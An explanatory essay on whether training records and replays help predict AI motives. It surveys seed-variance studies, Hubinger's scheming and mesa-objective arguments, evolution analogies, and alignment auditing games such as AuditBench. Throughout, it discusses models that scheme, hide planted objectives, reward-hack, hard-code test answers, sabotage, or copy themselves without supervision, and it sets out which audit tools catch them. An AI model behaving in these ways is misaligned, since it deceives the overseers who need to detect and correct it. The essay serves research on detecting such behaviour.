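Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can rerun any step on several kinds of hardware and get exactly the same result. They had to fix the order of every sum, which made training about five times slower than with standard software. One of the 48 chips they used would need more than two years to repeat the whole run, so they rely on many volunteers to check separate steps.

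A rounding error in the last digit can affect the outcome of training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained small image classifiers, 100 for each source of variation. When they changed only the starting weights, pairs of finished classifiers disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the images. When the only difference was uncontrolled variation in the low-level calculations, pairs disagreed on an average of 10.5%.

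They then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. In one case, the altered classifier's accuracy differed from the original's by ten percentage points after three passes through the data, although both finished at about 90%. Over many runs, this change produced roughly as much variation as a new seed.

To repeat a training run exactly, a developer needs to know the hardware and low-level software as well as the seed, so the record of a fully logged model should include all three. But an exact repeat only produces the same network, with the same unknown motives. It is useful mainly for checking the record and for confirming that any difference in another replay comes from what the developer changed.

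### High and low path dependence

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes two ways that training might work. If training has high path dependence, runs with the same setup can produce very different models, depending on what each network happens to learn along the way. If it has low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

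If path dependence is low, we could predict a model's motives from the data, the rewards and the network's inductive bias, and largely ignore the order of events. Findings from one run would apply to other runs, including similar ones at other companies. If path dependence is high, we would have to follow each run step by step.

Hubinger's main concern is scheming, in which a network works out what its developers want and pretends to want the same. A network that acquires the intended goals before it understands that it is in training would gain nothing by scheming. But if it understands training while its own goals are only roughly right, it could score higher in training by scheming. Two runs on the same data could therefore produce opposite motives because the network learned the goals and learned about training in a different order.

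In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly toward the view that AI training has low path dependence. One reason was an experiment in which a network failed at arithmetic for a long time and then settled on the exact method, apparently regardless of what it had been doing before.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) separates several claims covered by the term "path dependence", including that runs differ in their results, that a check partway through predicts the final result, and that an early intervention has a lasting effect. Some of these can be true without the others. If runs differ but a midway check predicts little, a developer faces the disadvantages of high path dependence without the chance to catch a problem early.

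### Models that agree on most things

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

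The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Many had apparently learned to answer yes whenever both sentences contained the same words, which had usually been correct in training. Accuracy was reasonably consistent across models on most other kinds of unusual sentence.

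These runs all started from the same pretrained model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) instead compares fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size usually learned at the same pace and reached similar accuracy on standard tests. The exceptions were two runs at the largest size, in which the loss spiked during training.

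Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is how often two models give the same answer and c is how often they would by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, c is 25%, so two models with a κ of 0.5 would give the same answer only about 62% of the time.

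Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. Noisy tests could similarly mislead anyone who reruns training to study a model's motives, by making a stable trait look like a product of chance.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of the same runs to compare the probabilities that models assign to the next token. Their measure is

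D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that two models give each possible token. D is zero if the models agree completely. If one model gives two options 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, D is 0.37.

At first, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities. By about step 256, the models have learned how common each word is, and their predictions agree closely. Their predictions then diverge until about step 2,000 as they learn to use context in different ways, though all of them keep getting better at prediction. After that, the models slowly become more alike, and larger ones do so faster. The smallest models finish about as far apart as they began.

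This is a good reason to think much larger models might converge further, but the largest model in the study has about one-eightieth as many weights as the larger Olmo 3. On rare words, models finished further apart than they started. A difference in motives could likewise appear only in rare situations, such as when an AI has a chance to disable its own oversight, and average agreement would not reveal it.

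### The same loss but different generalization

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, built a world small enough that they could pretrain a model on it 278 times. It contains 5,175 real cities, each identified only by a code. The training text consists of statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The model isn't given the cities' coordinates, so it has to infer the map from these statements.

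After pretraining, Yang and Park taught each model a new task, finding the angle between two lines that connect cities. In every training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were in the rest of the world. Each test question mixed cities from both groups. A model should be able to answer these questions if it has a single coherent map, but not if it has two badly aligned maps.

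The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 did no better than models that could not have aligned the two maps. Most did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, with a typical accuracy of 0.89, so neither the loss nor an ordinary test would have shown which models would do better on the mixed test.

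The differences appeared well before the end of pretraining. Yang and Park went back to the point where each run first reached a certain loss and taught the model the new task from there. The results correlated at 0.84 with those from the finished models. A check during pretraining can therefore be informative if it tests the right thing.

Yang and Park tested whether good models owed their success to their starting weights or to the order of their data. They took ten runs and combined each one's starting weights with each one's data order, making 100 models. Neither factor explained success by itself. Models with the best original run's starting weights averaged only 0.15 when trained with other data orders, and models with its data order averaged 0.18 when trained from other starting weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each beating both of the original runs that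 supplied its weights and data order. They ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to randomness in the hardware.

The difference between good and bad runs apparently came from the models' internal activity. Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activity on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this training while teaching them the new task. Their accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor model to match the good model's predictions instead made their outputs more alike but left accuracy at 0.07. Two models can therefore behave very similarly on familiar text and still learn different things from the same later examples.

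The same technique worked in two small language models that had to combine separately learned facts about invented people. In one model, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.40. But Yang and Park measured an ability rather than a motive, and they did not find a property of the internal map that reliably predicts success. Nobody knows whether the outcome of pretraining depends so much on chance in large models.

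Events early in pretraining can leave traces in larger models too. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, began some runs with 500 updates on artificial data, mainly sequences of nested brackets. A model with 3 billion weights still benefited after more than 47,000 further updates on ordinary text. But this change was deliberate, and the effects of accidental changes may fade faster.

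### Reinforcement learning and admitting failure

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a trait that is closer to a motive. They used a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small model that already admitted many of its failures, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on whether it solved the puzzle, not on whether it admitted failure.

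After training in 20 runs with different seeds, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. They admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures, and otherwise said nothing about them or claimed to have succeeded. Average honesty barely changed, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% afterward, but half the models became more honest than the original and half became less honest. Puzzle-solving varied less across runs than honesty did, a contrast that resembles the one between fitness and cell size in Travisano's bacteria.

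Repeating the training exactly produced identical models in all five attempts. Feng and colleagues then kept the seed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which should affect only rounding. Across six versions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

They also forked runs at step 150 of 300, restoring everything and changing only the random choices in later rollouts. In the most variable of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. The spread was usually much smaller, with a typical standard deviation of ten percentage points. Still, in the most variable run, checking the model at the halfway point could not have shown how honest it would become. This is nearly the opposite of what Yang and Park found, so a single conclusion about path dependence is unlikely to hold for every kind of training.

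How much a trait varies between runs seems to depend largely on how tightly training constrains it. Feng and colleagues taught models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to indicate when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

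*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly found that the accuracy of a model with 35 billion weights varied more between seeds than between any of the recipes tested, but the language it reasoned in stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning more strongly reinforces strategies that the model already uses often, so early leads can grow. In Geodesic's toy model, this happens even between equally good strategies. Suppose strategies A and B always succeed and everything else fails. With exact updates, a model that starts with A at 20% and B at 10% will use A about 92% of the time and B about 7% by the time it succeeds in 99% of attempts. If A and B start out equal, the first few rollouts can decide which one becomes dominant. Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduce this effect of chance.

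Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. If an aligned and a misaligned motive lead to equally good performance on the training tasks, whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. The training curves look the same whichever motive dominates, and the difference appears only in a new situation. If one strategy earns more reward than the other, an early lead for the worse one can delay the better one, but in this model enough training eventually removes the lead. Geodesic stresses that the toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

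Developers may be able to make training less path-dependent. When Feng and colleagues penalized their model for departing from its original behavior on failed attempts, runs differed much less in how often the model admitted failure. The penalty also made the small model solve fewer puzzles.

### Why there are so few replays

Yang and Park trained their toy model 278 times. Training the larger Olmo 3 that many times would cost about $765 million, based on Ettinger and colleagues' estimate of what it cost to train once. The leading companies' models cost even more, so nobody outside those companies can rerun their pretraining even once, and the companies have little reason to do it many times.

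Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. They mention another team that trained ten models with 7 billion weights, but on only 210 billion tokens each, less than 4% of Olmo 3's training data. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran nearly every version of their experiment once.

Even in post-training, which is usually cheaper to repeat, researchers often do only a few runs. Jose and Stastny did four or five per condition in their experiments on reward hacking. That was enough to detect a large difference between conditions, but not enough to learn much about rare outcomes. If five runs all produce well-behaved models, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five good runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, a developer would need about 300 runs, all good.

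With so few runs, researchers can also easily mistake luck for the effect of a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with each of two rewards. One effect was positive in one run and negative in another with the same reward, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards.

Repeated post-training is also limited because every run starts from the same pretrained model. In Yang and Park's experiments, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in a random sample of models, and the seed for later training for much less. A company that repeated only its post-training could get the same motive every time and conclude that its recipe was reliable, even though a new pretraining run would have led to a different motive.

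### What a hundred replays would tell us

Suppose a developer could afford 100 complete replays of a training recipe, and 90 of them produced a model that wants to help its users. The developer could compare this result with those of other recipes and choose the recipe with the fewest bad outcomes. Regulators could ask for the same figures.

For the one model the company plans to release, however, 90% is only a starting probability. Another thousand replays would just make that figure more precise, so someone still has to examine the model itself.

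The developer would also need a way to classify the 100 models. Feng and colleagues could count admissions of failure because they had the right answers. If a helpful model and one that only pretends to be helpful pass all the same tests, nobody can tell which of the 100 models are helpful.

Replays can identify causes in the training recipe. For example, adding a marker to the prompts made the use of a phrase repeatable. It is much harder to explain why one particular run turned out as it did. If adding the same numbers in a different order would have made a model honest, then the outcome depended on rounding. But it also depended on any number of other tiny details, and none of them explains why the recipe allowed both outcomes. A better explanation is that the reward was the same whether or not the model was honest.

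Forking a training run at different checkpoints can narrow the search. If 20% of continuations from one checkpoint end in an honest model, and 90% from a later checkpoint do, something between the two checkpoints made honesty more likely, and a developer could look for it in the log. Other runs may drift gradually, with no such turning point.

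## Whether complete records set AI apart from evolution

Natural selection favored people who left many surviving descendants, yet people use contraception and some choose to have no children. Several AI researchers warn that if thousands of generations of selection for reproduction did not make people want descendants above everything else, training an AI to be helpful may not make it want to help. Critics of the comparison reply that developers can log, inspect and repeat training, so it need not have the same result as evolution.

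### Four advantages over natural selection

The critics' case has four premises:

1. Developers know which data and rewards a network received.
2. They choose the data and rewards with a purpose in mind.
3. They can examine the network's internal activity and test it in situations of their own design.
4. If they dislike the result, they can change the training and try again.

Natural selection has no knowledge or purposes, and it can't inspect a brain before its owner reproduces. Only the first premise is strictly about records, although the others partly depend on them. For example, a developer can't undo a mistake without a checkpoint from before it.

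All four premises are broadly true, although a model's own behavior affects which rewards it receives, and retraining a leading model from scratch costs too much to do often.

Pope argues that evolution shapes only the genes that build a brain, so a person born today, who grows up among supermarkets and pharmacies, is a new training run on different data rather than an ancestral mind moved to a new environment. If an AI behaves well in training and badly in use, however, the same network has behaved differently in two settings. We expect two people who grew up in different worlds to behave differently, so Pope thinks the differences between modern people and their ancestors are no evidence that a trained network will behave differently in use than it did in training.

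This holds for people who grow up with contraception, but women who were already adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had done most of their learning without it, and many took it anyway. Their aims probably hadn't changed. They had wanted love, sex and a manageable family all along, and the pill let them have these without having more children.

Pope illustrates the mistake with a fictional carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure in the same way, a developer would have to build a learner whose goal did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised.

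That is a strong reason not to expect the same failure from the same cause, but other causes can produce it. The CoinRun agents had no genes, culture or generations, and they still learned the wrong goal.

### Did people stray from what evolution selected?

Another objection is that people haven't departed from their evolutionary history as much as the warning assumes. Selection favored particular traits, such as hunger, lust and attachment to infants, in particular conditions. "Fitness" is only a measure of how well a variant did, and different variants can do well when conditions change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones spread again when the air became cleaner. Most people still eat, fall in love and look after their babies, so by this standard people have kept their aims in a very new environment.

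The disagreement is partly another case of the grain problem. If the target was "leave as many descendants as possible", people miss it badly. A man could father dozens of children with little effort by donating to sperm banks, but very few men try. If the target was a long list of specific drives, most people hit it. The kibbutz children who lost interest in their companions hit only the second target.

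For an AI, the broad description is usually the one that matters. The models that learned to copy hints in their arithmetic questions did what training had reinforced, but their developers wanted a model that could do arithmetic and would still count them as failures.

Another reason people don't care about their genetic fitness is specific to evolution. No early human had the concept of a gene, so none could have wanted to spread their genes, and selection can't favor a desire that nobody has. A language model, by contrast, has read a great deal about what developers want from AI before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce the intended motive from the start. This may be the best reason to think developers can do better than evolution did, although the model has also read about graders and rewards, so training could reinforce a desire for reward instead.

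### An argument that takes the training objective as known

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized for from what the system itself optimizes. A designer optimizes a bottle cap for holding water in, but the cap doesn't pursue anything. A neural network might, if it searches through possible plans for those that do best by some standard of its own. If we assume it always finds the best plan, we can describe training in two lines:

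θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, π_θ is the behavior they produce, E is an average, and argmax means "whichever choice makes this largest". O_base is the base objective, the standard used in training, such as the total reward. O_mesa is the mesa-objective, the standard the network uses to choose its actions. In the first line, training selects the weights whose behavior scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network selects the behavior that scores best on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the first line only through behavior, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior get the same training score.

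Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals would lead it to different places. A complete training record would contain every maze, door and reward, but both goals would fit it perfectly.

In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp lights up. An agent that wants light and one that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can. Someone who reads the log can see from the timing that the developers rewarded the light and not the press, but the agent may still want to press buttons.

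The argument starts from the premise that developers control the base objective directly but can't specify the mesa-objective, so it doesn't depend on missing records. It does depend on the network having goals, and Hubinger and colleagues leave open when training produces networks that have them. The argument would not apply to a network that had only a patchwork of habits.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen. One case is enough to show this, however little we know about the Pleistocene, but we can't infer from it how often mismatches happen or how large they are. Experiments such as CoinRun now provide better examples, because researchers can change the training data and see how this affects the agent's goal.

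### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and they expect it to be similarly hard to predict what powerful AIs will want. In a reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote Yudkowsky and Soares's denial that there will be a "simple, predictable relationship" between what an AI's makers intend and what results. They object that the book's central argument rests on an analogy rather than on evidence.

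Missing records do matter to this stronger claim. If we had a complete record of the Pleistocene, we could see that sugar and fat were scarce and that people who sought them out did better. We could then predict that their descendants would enjoy a food with plenty of both, though we probably couldn't predict that the food would be frozen. Some of evolution's apparent unpredictability may therefore be due to our ignorance of what happened. With a training record, we should be able to make at least rough predictions like this about an AI.

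A rough prediction may not be enough when an AI is powerful. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that optimizing hard for something often leads to an extreme, and that similar goals lead to different outcomes at extremes. Someone who always picks the sweetest wild fruit will usually get plenty of energy. In a modern shop, the sweetest thing on the shelf may be an artificial sweetener with almost no energy. The shopper has the same taste as in the forest but more options. Likewise, an AI in training can't choose to run its own company or copy itself to other computers, so its developers have no log of what it does when it can.

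Part of the warning still holds. We can know exactly what we trained an AI for without knowing what we got, and the difference may matter most when the AI faces choices unlike any in training. Yudkowsky and Soares need more than this to conclude that the difference would be disastrous. They also claim that some problems would stay hidden until AIs had reflected at length or built other AIs. Both claims need their own evidence, and human evolution provides little of it.

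### Breeders, dogs and feral AIs

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues, in reply to the book, that training a model for a task is more like breeding than natural selection. The difference matters particularly for selfishness. Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will make AIs selfish and power-hungry because it meets Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. AI companies build many models, drop the unsuccessful ones and base new models on the rest.

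Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet these conditions. Breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, and that AI development so far resembles domestication because people decide which systems to copy and release. They don't think this makes AI safe, because some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AIs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become very dangerous if they "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision, since those best at surviving and acquiring resources would spread.

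Complete records make little difference to this argument. People turned wolves into dogs long before anyone kept a pedigree, and a perfect log of feral AIs competing for computing power would not make them less selfish. It matters more who decides which systems get copied, and whether they can see the traits they want to avoid. A breeder can't select against a bad temper that a dog never shows. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on this limit: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

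An intelligent AI might hide its selfishness once it understood how people were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer Hubinger and colleagues, who describe how a network could acquire an unwanted goal through ordinary generalization, with no selection for selfishness, and then have a reason to hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument does not rule out such cases. To rule them out, developers would need a way to detect goals that a model conceals.

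### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this problem into a game. They gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking, trained it to keep the objective secret, and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

This result is encouraging, but the game didn't isolate the effect of having records. The teams had different access to the model's weights and training data, and they probably also differed in skill. With only four teams, we can't separate these influences, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

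AI agents can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like, because each new copy starts without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigates models by chatting with them, searching their training data and examining their internal activity. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools and began to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and further checks confirmed this.

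In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If runs succeeded independently and someone could always recognize the right answer, four runs would reach about 43% (1 − 0.87⁴) and ten would reach 75%. The agents therefore probably repeated one another's mistakes or failed to recognize some correct answers.

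Anthropic found that the keys to winning the game were interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data, which finds text by its meaning and not just its exact words. This is direct evidence that a training record can help auditors find a hidden goal. But it comes from one model, and Anthropic used the same game to develop and test its agent.

The data may also have been unusually helpful to auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues later trained models on documents that describe a behavior, and say the work by Marks and colleagues inspired the method. An auditor who can search such documents may find a description of the behavior.

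### Auditing without the training data

AuditBench, a set of 56 models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests what auditors can find without training data. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secretly favoring Russia's interests or being skeptical of AI regulation. Half the models learned their behavior from 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about imaginary tests in which the model had shown the behavior. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behavior, using a stronger method for half.

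An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
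| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second AI model generated a wide range of prompts. Without that model, these tools were no better than conversation alone.

The most successful tools worked partly by recovering pieces of the training data from the model. In one case, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training conversations presumably had. With this clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Having a model continue plain text worked best on the models that had learned from documents, with success rates of 82.6% and 86.6%.

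Results were much worse for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The missing data would have been very useful, because half of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behavior. Someone who read ten at random would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once.

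AuditBench gives only modest support to the premise that developers can inspect the network. Tools that examine or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. In one such model, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find skepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But on models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on average.

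Agents also misread good evidence. One model hard-coded the expected test answers when given impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, they read summaries describing a model as increasingly enthusiastic and mistook this for sycophancy. Auditors with a complete training record could easily make the same kind of mistake.

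Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test of whether Anthropic's pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. The result is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, since an audit with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time.

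### Why planted goals may be easier to find

In all these tests, researchers planted the goal, so they knew whether the auditors were right. They also wrote training examples to teach that goal and little else. Ordinary training records aren't built around one known goal. For example, nobody could have learned why preference tuning made Olmo 3 more sycophantic just by reading the pairs of answers.

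Planting a goal may also leave a clearer mark on the network. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity. An AI agent that compared this activity before and after fine-tuning could often work out what the training had been about. A goal that developed gradually over many kinds of task may be more spread out. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so keeping records helps inspection here too.

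The auditors in these games usually also have the advantage of knowing that there is something to find. AuditBench gives each model one behavior that can be described in a sentence. A real model may have no hidden goal or several, and a motive that nobody designed may not have a short description.

On the other hand, some natural faults are easier to find than planted ones, because the model doesn't hide them. ChatGPT's users could see the goblins. The hard case is a natural goal that the model has a reason to conceal. Planting a goal and training the model not to confess it only approximates that case.

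This uncertainty limits how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a hidden goal is 20% before the audit and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds hidden goals 42% of the time, as Anthropic's combined agents did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 13%. If natural goals are harder to find and the audit catches only 10% of them, it falls only to about 18%.

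A full record is more useful once a developer suspects a particular rival motive. A developer who suspects that the agent in the maze wants red things rather than doors can search the log and find that every door was red. The developer can then paint some doors blue, put red objects in the corners, and watch where the agent goes. If it goes to the red objects, the developer can retrain it with doors of many colors.
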